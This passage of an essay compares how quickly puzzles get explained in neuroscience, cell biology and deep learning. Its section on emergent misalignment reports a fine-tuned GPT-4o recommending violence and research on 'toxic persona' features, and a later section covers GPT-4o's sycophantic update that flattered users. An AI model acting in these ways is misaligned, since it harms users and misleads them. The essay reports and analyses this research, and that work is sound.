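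Randi and colleagues then compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring. The two agreed in some ways. Directly connected neurons, for example, were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing. The simulation predicted the size of responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. The researchers next let the simulation use whatever connection strengths and signs best fit the measurements, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

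Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing small proteins called *neuropeptides* that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it should barely affect, judging by the wiring. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these responses were weak or absent. Across the whole head, signals in the mutants matched the wiring better than signals in ordinary worms did, though still not well. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides. In another pair, the neuron AFD excites AIY overall because of the neuropeptides it releases, even though it has the machinery to inhibit AIY through a synapse.

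Biologists have never been able to observe the worm fully, in 1986 or since, so it is a poor example for people who argue that complete access doesn't bring understanding. The 2023 atlas leaves out a third of the neuron pairs in the head and all of the rest of the body, and it is based on tests of only one neuron at a time. The worms were held still during the experiment, and even when free, worms of this strain crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses also varied between worms, and between trials on the same worm.

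The wiring may also be more informative than the first comparison suggested. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a later model from the same laboratory, which learned from part of the atlas and then predicted the rest. Its predictions were good when signals could travel only along the worm's real connections, and poor when the connections were scrambled or the signals were unrestricted. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The earlier simulation had failed partly because biologists didn't know enough about what the wires do.

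### How much people understand about the worm

Some specialists object to the premise that the worm is a mystery. When people say that nobody knows how its brain works, Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, answers, "Yes, we do!" In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, she said that the wiring diagram helped researchers learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours, and that they consult it for every experiment.

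For example, a worm wriggles backward when something pokes its head and forward when something touches its tail. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie used the wiring diagram to predict which neurons between the touch sensors and the muscles drive each movement. He destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions. Researchers have since used the diagram to study how worms respond to temperature and chemicals, mate, and lay eggs.

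Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, took the other side in a debate at Columbia University. He agreed that people had built many elegant experiments on the diagram, but argued that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything", because nobody had a comprehensive model of how the nervous system produces behaviour. He and Bargmann disagree less than it seems, because she was describing what people have learned by using the diagram with many other tools, and he was talking about the diagram alone. Bargmann also opposed a crash programme to map larger brains, because she thought researchers were "not quite good enough" at reading such maps.

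Much less is understood about behaviour that is more complicated than a reflex. A worm keeps switching between crawling forward and reversing, which helps it search for food. Morrison and Young (2025) wrote in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* that relatively little was known about how the neurons between its senses and its muscles jointly produce such decisions. Their model simulates 15 of these neurons, using the recorded activity of 112 others as input. It switches direction much as real worms do, with a realistic pattern of activity across the 15 neurons. They took the locations of the connections from the wiring diagram but had to estimate the strengths and signs of the synapses from recordings.

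Even a much smaller circuit can be hard to understand from its wiring. About 30 neurons control the stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. One group squeezes the outlet of the stomach, and another moves a set of internal teeth. Certain chemicals can make a neuron switch from the first group to the second without changing the wiring, so someone with only the diagram would not know which rhythm the neuron was helping to produce.

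### Predictions from the fly's wiring

The fruit fly's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm's nervous system, but its wiring has led to a series of successful predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron obeys the same two equations:

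$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. Without input, v settles at a resting value, v₀, of −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, g rises or falls by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them and then fades within a few thousandths of a second (τ_s is 5 milliseconds and τ_m is 20). The neuron fires if v exceeds −45 millivolts. Solving the equations shows that a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once to fire, or fewer if each acts several times in quick succession. The team adjusted only the 0.275 and took the other constants from earlier work.

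Shiu and colleagues tested the simulation mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its *proboscis*, a tube-like mouthpart. In one test, they activated 106 types of neuron, first in the simulation and then with light in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. That makes 101 correct predictions, but predicting "no extension" every time would have given 92, because only 14 types had this effect. Of all 164 predictions, 91 per cent were consistent with experiments. Excluding this test, the figure was 84 per cent.

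Biologists had thought that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to food, but the simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress the proboscis response, and experiments confirmed this. The simulation's accuracy depended on the real wiring. Sugar neurons activated the motor neuron for the proboscis in every simulation with the true connections, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection strengths.

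In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless another input is already activating it. The simulation therefore missed a neuron called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides.

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe other predictions that came from the fly's wiring and that experiments later confirmed:

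- **Breathing.** Researchers found the motor neurons that control the fly's breathing holes. From their connections they predicted one pathway that opens the holes during flight and another that closes them when the fly is short of water.
- **Escape.** They picked out eight neurons that should influence the fly's emergency take-off. Activating them with light made the main escape neuron easier to trigger.
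- **Vision.** Some cells had seemed to run in random directions across the visual system. Their connections divided them into three groups, each aligned with the hexagonal grid of the eye, which suggested that they help the fly see shapes.

A review like this naturally features predictions that worked, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. Kyllmann and Keesey also judge that the wiring has been "necessary but rarely sufficient", since it doesn't show how strong a synapse is, what state the animal is in, or how the animal's neural connections change with experience.

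### An untrained fly brain in a simulated body

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues put a simulated nervous system into a simulated fly, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Their network of 172,433 neurons is based on a newer map that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. They kept the equations and constants of Shiu and colleagues and didn't train anything.

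The researchers first tested 15 pathways without the body, choosing ones whose roles biologists already knew. They wrote down what would count as success before each test, then repeated the test on a rewired network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven pathways passed completely. Signals usually got through when a pathway supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input.

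Minnick and colleagues traced several of the failures to facts that the map leaves out. The fly's main escape neuron didn't activate the motor neuron for jumping, because the two share only 13 chemical synapses in the map. In a real fly they also have an electrical link, and the pathway worked when the researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for it. When the network was driving a body but was otherwise silent, two steering neurons turned the fly away from the side on which the researchers activated them, whereas a real fly turns towards that side. In a living fly these neurons work partly by reducing activity on one side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. With some background input from the senses, they mostly turned the fly the right way.

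The simulated fly then had to find sources of odour among walls. It reached 95 per cent of them with the real wiring and 18 per cent with the rewired network. The researchers also replayed a successful fly's recorded leg commands with its senses off, starting from a slightly rotated position. It then reached only 2 per cent, so the successful fly had been responding to its surroundings.

This is an impressive result, but the wiring contributed less to it than the scores suggest. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn. The network supplied a single number, the *valence*, which determined whether the fly turned towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. In a simpler arena with three sources, the fly found none of them after the researchers removed the *mushroom body*, the part of the brain that produces this number. When they then fixed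 the valence at a constant value, the fly found all three every time, so a constant worked as well as the number the real wiring produced.

The number can't have depended much on the odour either. In real flies, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells. In the simulation it activated 68 per cent, and 67 per cent were active with no odour. Minnick and colleagues traced this to one class of synapse in the smell system, and reducing its strength to 15 per cent brought activity down to a realistic level. Both the original and the adjusted fly could learn to avoid an odour, but the original learned to avoid it just as well when the punishment signal came without any odour, so it hadn't learned to associate the two. The adjusted fly avoided the odour only if the punishment had come with it.

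*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *simulation*, which matches what a system does, from an *emulation*, which does so by the same internal causes. By that standard, the fly's odour-seeking is largely a simulation, because someone wrote the rule that produces the turns. The proboscis circuit is closer to an emulation, because the signal passes from sensor to motor neuron through the fly's own connections.

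### A cell with genes nobody could explain

The minimal cell shows that people can choose a system's parts without knowing what those parts do. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute started with the genome of a simple bacterium, worked out which genes it could live without, and manufactured a shorter genome from the rest. The version they announced in 2016, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, and the researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of them. They had kept these genes because the cell died or grew too slowly without them.

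Researchers could read and rewrite every letter of the minimal cell's genome, and they knew that removing a gene did harm. But they didn't know what almost a third of the genes did, so the cell was engineered but not fully designed. Later work has found roles for some of those genes. Similarly, the lesion experiment showed that every game needs the same 1,560 transistors, but not what those transistors do.

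Biologists have also tried to simulate entire cells. A 2012 model covered *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome. A 2026 model covers JCVI-syn3A, a version of the minimal cell with a few genes restored, and shows where molecules are in the cell as well as how many there are. Both simulate a complete life cycle, including metabolism, gene expression, chromosome copying and membrane growth.

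Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, call these models substantial achievements but doubt that the models have explained much yet. They argue that people can learn about a mechanism from a model only if experiments determine its free parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and people can see how those parameters produce its behaviour.

A model can predict a cell's behaviour without using the true rates of the processes inside it. Suppose a cell makes a protein in two steps, and only the product of the two rates affects what researchers can measure. If the measurements require a product of 12, rates of 2 and 6 fit perfectly, and so do rates of 3 and 4, so the model can predict the cell's behaviour with either pair. Whole-cell models have a great many parameters, and modellers have often borrowed the values from related organisms or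 different conditions.

Gelens and colleagues illustrate the second condition with the cell cycle in early frog embryos, whose cells divide at regular intervals. A protein called cyclin B builds up and activates an enzyme that drives the cell into division. When the enzyme is active enough, a switch turns on the machinery that destroys cyclin B. The enzyme's activity then falls until the switch turns off, and cyclin B builds up again. Like a thermostat, the switch turns on and off at different levels, which keeps the enzyme's activity rising and falling between them.

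They compared two models of this rhythm:

| | Detailed model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing quantities | 5 | 2 |
| Free parameters | 13 | 3 |
| How it represents the switch | The reactions between the molecules | A response curve measured in experiments |
| Reproduces the rhythm | Yes | Yes |

The simple model shows that the rhythm needs only the switch and the production and destruction of cyclin B. It is also much easier to explore. Testing ten values of each parameter in every combination takes 1,000 runs for the simple model and 10 trillion for the detailed one, which at 1,000 runs a second would take one second and about 317 years. The detailed model also fits the same 40-minute rhythm with a wider range of cyclin B production and destruction rates, because its other parameters can compensate. But only the detailed model can explain how the molecules form a switch, so biologists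 need both.

Gelens and colleagues don't think size is the main problem. Some models of the cell's internal skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, yet people can analyse them because a few rules govern all the parts. They also think whole-cell models may bring understanding, and they want researchers to take these models apart by checking which pieces they can remove without losing a behaviour and which parameters control it. Elhage and colleagues used a similar strategy when they studied copying in two-layer transformers before looking for it in larger ones.

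### Missing data and missing concepts

We can separate the two kinds of difficulty by asking what would still be unclear if researchers could measure everything. They could measure everything in the chip, and their methods still didn't find the adders and registers, so they lacked only the concepts. But those concepts already existed, and an engineer could have explained them in an afternoon.

The worm mostly shows the effect of missing data. The signs and strengths of its connections and its neuropeptide signals were largely unmeasured for decades, so the slow progress in understanding it is weak evidence about systems that people can observe fully. But better data would not remove the whole problem. The model that learned from the signal atlas predicts responses well, but the neuroscientist Hannes Buelow told The Transmitter that the model does not show people where the causes lie. People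 would still have to work out a description they could follow.

Missing data also explain most of the known failures in the fly. Predictions improved once researchers had the wiring, and adding one missing link repaired the escape pathway. But most of these tests covered short pathways with a known purpose, for which biologists already had the right concepts. For example, they knew that sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis and which motor neuron to watch. So the successes are weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody yet knows how to divide into parts.

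The minimal cell still has unexplained genes, and finding out what their proteins do will take more experiments. The whole-cell simulation also needs better measurements, but even with a perfect value for every parameter, someone would still have to find out which of its thousands of details matter.

Researchers who have a neural network's weights can already observe the whole network, so the slow progress on worms and flies is a poor guide to how long they will need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of brains are still severely short of data, and that by September 2025 nobody had recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The chip is a closer comparison because its data were complete, but its designers had already worked out the concepts needed to explain it, while researchers still have to find the concepts that explain most of what a large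 network does.

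## How long explanations have taken

If explanations are slow mainly because data is scarce, puzzles about neural networks should be explained quickly, since researchers can observe the whole system from the start. The table lists five such puzzles alongside two from older engineering.

| Phenomenon | First report | Best-known explanation | What it explains | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
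| Grokking: a network memorises, then abruptly generalises | 2021–22 | An algorithm based on rotations, plus slow removal of memorised answers (2023) | How one small transformer adds, and why its score jumps | Why the delay occurs in networks generally |
| Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow harmful task makes a model harmful elsewhere | February 2025 | Features that represent villainous characters (June 2025) | Why a narrow task has broad effects | Whether these features are the cause, and how to measure the effect |
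| GPT-4o's sycophancy | April 2025 | Changes to the training rewards (May 2025) | Why one update flattered users more than the last | How much each change mattered, and why models flatter at all |
| Batch normalisation speeds up training | February 2015 | A smoother loss (2018), in place of the original explanation | Why larger training steps become safe | Whether one account covers all architectures |
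| Adversarial examples: tiny changes make a network mislabel a picture | December 2013 | Fragile but useful patterns in the data (2019) | Why one altered picture can fool many networks | How much is due to the data and how much to the network |
| Steam engines waste most of their heat | From 1712 | Thermodynamics (1824–1851) | The most work any heat engine can do | Nothing basic |
| A moving bicycle can balance without a rider | By the 1890s | Several effects that steer it into a fall (equations 1899, experiment 2011) | Whether a given design is stable | Whether any simple rule covers all designs |

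### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do after 12. The network got nearly all of these equations right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to get the other half right.

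A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside a similar network. They had trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network treats addition as rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πk/113 times the number, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. The *frequency*, k, determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
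2. It combines these sines and cosines, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together.
3. It scores every possible answer, c, by how closely its angle matches that total:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The α's are fixed multipliers. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer scores highest. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not reliably separate the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99.

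Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. They then checked earlier points in training and found that the algorithm had formed gradually, while the network's score on new sums was still poor. The score jumped only after *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, had removed the memorised answers.

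Few explanations of a trained network are this complete, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that much of this one applies only to modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that even on that task, some transformers learn a different algorithm, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method of adding angles. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules too, though it was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

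The role of weight decay is also in doubt. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint on the weights, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took almost a million steps. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites another network that grokked without it, and whose weights grew during the change. Other theorists think the network first memorises with nearly fixed internal features and only later learns better ones. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) argues that useful features and small weights are not enough if the attention heads fail to pick out the relevant tokens. Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a true phase transition, like freezing, or just a steep change, a question that *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) tries to make testable.

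*To Grok Grokking* (2026) states that none of the earlier explanations included a complete, rigorous proof, and provides one for ridge regression, a statistical method much simpler than a transformer. Almost five years after the 2022 paper, researchers still don't agree on what causes the delay.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave some shocking answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence to make quick money.

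OpenAI's researchers had an explanation by June. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen, adjusted these one at a time, and found ten that strongly affected the model's behaviour. Turning up the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They think the model had already learned to represent such characters in its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made it behave more like them.

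Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provided further support in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four models with public weights, and adjusting single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

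*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the average training question in the model's activations. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that they had only instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern. When Li and colleagues rewrote some training data in another format, such as medical advice as code, misalignment fell by about half on average, even though the content was the same.

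Distance predicts which questions will get bad answers, but not which parts of the network produce them, so both accounts could be partly right. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model worse, which is harder to reconcile with a single shared cause.

Even the basic observations have been hard to establish. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, retrained a misaligned model on good financial advice and found that it seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. The resistance disappeared when they made the good and bad answers equally long. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the length difference was in answers Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, so it casts no doubt on the original misalignment.

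Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues still described the cause as open in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). They sort the rival accounts into three groups, according to whether they emphasise personas, the intentions that the training data implies, or the training process itself. Researchers have tested each group of accounts on different models and data, so the results can't be compared directly. Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination, and found that models with almost the same score on the usual overall measure had very different profiles. Researchers took four months to find a feature that controls the behaviour, but after 21 months they were still working out exactly what they should be explaining.

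### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy much faster. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, saw within two days that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

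That is a lag of about a week, and, as Potts noted, OpenAI reported no circuit. A different kind of access helped. OpenAI knew what it had changed since the last version, which gave it a short list of possible causes, and it could restore the old version. Neuroscientists have no such list when an animal starts behaving strangely. But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report how much each change had contributed, and outsiders can't repeat the training to find out.

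Why language models flatter people in the first place is an older question, which researchers had been studying since at least 2022. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for training on human preferences to make it worse. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers. For a small amount of training, their result implies that this share changes by approximately

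$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where β is the strength of the training and the r's are the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them. If p is 30 per cent, β is 1 and agreeing earns 0.2 more on average, the share rises by about 4 percentage points. If the model never agrees to begin with, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

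*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers. In the collection with the largest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made false moral claims, raters in one collection clearly favoured agreement and those in another slightly favoured disagreement. The paper also found that showing a model a profile of the user made it agree inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues still called the source of sycophancy "unresolved" in October 2026, so OpenAI's quick explanation of one update did not settle the general question.

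### Batch normalisation and adversarial examples

*Batch normalisation* rescales each neuron's sums during training so that, across a small batch of examples, they average zero and have a standard spread. For example, sums of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. In February 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google reported that it let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. In the same paper, they proposed that normalisation helps by steadying the inputs to later layers, which otherwise keep shifting as the early layers learn.

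Many specialists accepted this explanation until 2018, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it by adding random noise after the normalisation. The noise changed at every step, which made the later layers' inputs less steady than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained much better than the unnormalised one. Santurkar's team proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step.

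Smoothness may not fully explain why batch normalisation helps, either. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that batch normalisation can make gradients explode in very deep networks that lack shortcuts between layers. In 2020 Soham De and Samuel Smith argued that batch normalisation helps very deep networks with shortcuts mainly by making each block of layers change its input very little at the start of training.

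The noise experiment needed only a small change to the code, and anyone could have run it in 2015. The first explanation lasted three years, even though the system was fully observable, because nobody had published that test.

The cause of adversarial examples has been an open question for longer. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a picture, and that the same altered picture often fooled other networks. They suspected that the networks were too irregular. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued almost the opposite, that networks are too close to linear, so many small changes to the input can add up to a large effect. For a neuron with 10,000 inputs and weights that average 0.1 in size, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the weighted sum increases that sum by 10,000 × 0.1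 × 0.01 = 10.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that tiny alterations to pictures can fool networks because of patterns in the data they learn from. They altered pictures until a network mislabelled them, for example by classifying a dog as a cat, and then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but the new network classified about 63 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, when chance was 10 per cent. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them. This also explains why different networks make the same mistakes, since they learn the same patterns. In 2025 Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued that superposition in the network also contributes, because overlapping features interfere with one another. Some of these explanations are compatible,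 but after 13 years researchers still don't agree on how much each one accounts for.

### Steam engines and bicycles

Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it, so a technology can work well long before anyone has a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines 112 years later, in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) gave thermodynamics its modern form around 1850, about 140 years after Newcomen's engine.

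But Newcomen and his customers did understand how his engine worked. Cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. What they lacked was a theory of how much work any engine could get from its heat. The answer, in its modern form, is that the share can never exceed

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed around 1 per cent.

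Steam engines were also much less observable than they looked. People could watch the piston and valves, but they could not follow the pressure inside the cylinder during a stroke until James Watt and his assistant John Southern developed an instrument for this in the 1790s, which Watt's firm kept secret for years. People also lacked the right concepts. Carnot still thought heat was a fluid that passed through an engine without being used up. Because both data and concepts were missing, the century-long wait for an explanation is weak evidence of how long it should take to explain systems that people can observe completely.

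The bicycle is a better comparison because every part of it is visible and experiments are cheap. A riderless bicycle pushed fast enough can stay upright for some distance because it steers towards the side it is falling to, which brings its wheels back underneath it. Francis Whipple published essentially correct equations for this in 1899, but people went on arguing about what causes the steering. One explanation was that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope and turns into the fall. Another was that the front wheel touches the ground slightly behind the steering axis, an offset called *trail*, so it swings into line like a wheel on a shopping trolley.

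In 2011 Jodi Kooijman and colleagues built a bicycle without the gyroscopic and trail effects, the two standard explanations for why a moving bicycle balances by itself. Extra wheels spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground slightly ahead of the steering axis, which removed the usual trail. The bicycle still balanced by itself, so neither effect is necessary. Its front section has a low centre of mass and tends to topple faster than the rest, as a short stick topples faster than a long one. This turns the steering into the fall.

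More than a century passed between the bicycle equations and the experiment that removed both standard explanations. Researchers are in a similar position with neural networks, whose equations they also know. The standard bicycle equations have only 25 design quantities, such as wheel sizes and the positions of masses, yet nobody has a simple rule for which designs will balance. But few people worked on the problem, and manufacturers could make good bicycles without the answer, so the delay doesn't prove that the problem was hard.

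### Why the lags are hard to compare

Explanations of deep learning look fast by a generous standard, which counts any serious explanation that has held up at least in part. The five lags are then about a week for GPT-4o, four months for emergent misalignment, a year each for grokking and adversarial examples, and just over three years for batch normalisation, with a median of one year. But specialists accepted the first explanation of batch normalisation when it came out, and counting that explanation would reduce its lag to zero and the median to four months. None of the five lags has ended by a strict standard, which requires a general account that most specialists accept.

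The length of the lag also depends on the start date. For GPT-4o, it could be measured from the April update or from March, which would make it several times as long. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. For the *E. coli* experiment, the lag could be measured from 2003, when the flask turned cloudy, or from 1988, when the bacteria first had the chance to evolve. People usually choose a start date after they know the outcome, and they can easily pick one that suits their argument.

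People also tend to remember the cases that were successfully explained, such as induction heads and grokking. A puzzle that a few students gave up on may never appear in print. Grokking was also an attractive target because, as Power and colleagues pointed out, anyone could reproduce it quickly on one graphics chip.

Leaving out unsolved cases causes a further bias, which some invented numbers make clear. Suppose that a field has solved five puzzles, with lags of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 3 years, and that three more are still open after 6, 8 and 12 years. The median lag of the solved puzzles is 1 year. With the open ones included, the list is

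$$0.5,\quad 1,\quad 1,\quad 2,\quad 3,\quad 6+,\quad 8+,\quad 12+$$

and the median is halfway between 2 and 3, or 2.5 years. This holds whenever the open puzzles end, because all three have already lasted longer than 3 years. The mean is less useful here, since it depends on how much longer they last.

Recent puzzles need more care. Add a ninth that has been open for 1.5 years. Treating 1.5 as its final lag would bring the median down to 2 years, as though the puzzle had been solved today. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they count each patient only for the period in which they observed them. Applied to the puzzles, their method works like this:

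- At 0.5 years researchers solve one of the nine, which leaves 8/9 unsolved.
- At 1 year they solve two of the remaining eight, which leaves 8/9 × 6/8, or 67 per cent.
- At 1.5 years the new puzzle drops out of the count, because nobody knows what happens to it next.
- At 2 years they solve one of the remaining five, which leaves 53 per cent.
- At 3 years they solve one of the remaining four, which leaves 40 per cent.

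The estimated median time to an explanation is 3 years, when the unsolved share first falls below half. That is three times the median for solved puzzles alone.

This bias favours young fields. Modern deep learning took off around 2012, so no puzzle that arose and was solved within it can have a lag of more than about 14 years, whereas biologists have solved some puzzles that were open for centuries. A list of solved puzzles would make deep learning look faster even if the two fields worked at the same speed.

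Neural networks also change much faster than the other systems in this comparison. Biologists still study the worm species that Brenner's group mapped, and Whipple's equations still apply to bicycles. But Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o in 2025, and a year later Li and colleagues used newer models from other developers. Most large language models don't use batch normalisation, so there is less reason to settle why it works. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Researchers could explain each model faster than biologists explain an animal and still fall further behind.

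### What a fair test would match

A fair test would start with unsolved puzzles, before anyone knows which will turn out to be easy. Researchers could list every unexplained effect reported in a given year at the main machine-learning conferences and in the main neuroscience journals. They would then follow every effect, including those that people abandon, and compare the lags by the method above.

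The systems compared would need to be similar in size. A network with a few hundred neurons could reasonably be compared with the worm, and one with a hundred thousand or more with the fly, although a living neuron does more than an artificial one. Comparing a human brain with a small transformer that adds numbers would mostly measure the difference in size. The effects being explained should also be ones that nobody designed.

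Both fields would have to meet the same standard of explanation, fixed in advance. One possible standard is whether an explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions, in tests set by judges from outside both fields. Finding a feature or a brain region that turns a behaviour up or down would not be enough by itself.

Finally, the test would have to count effort as well as time. If 200 people explain a network's behaviour in one year and 5 people explain a reflex in 20 years, the first group took 19 fewer years but used twice as much labour (200 person-years against 100). The bold forecast is about calendar time, while the cautious claim is about how much each person-year achieves. Effort is also getting harder to measure in person-years, because AI agents now run many of the experiments.
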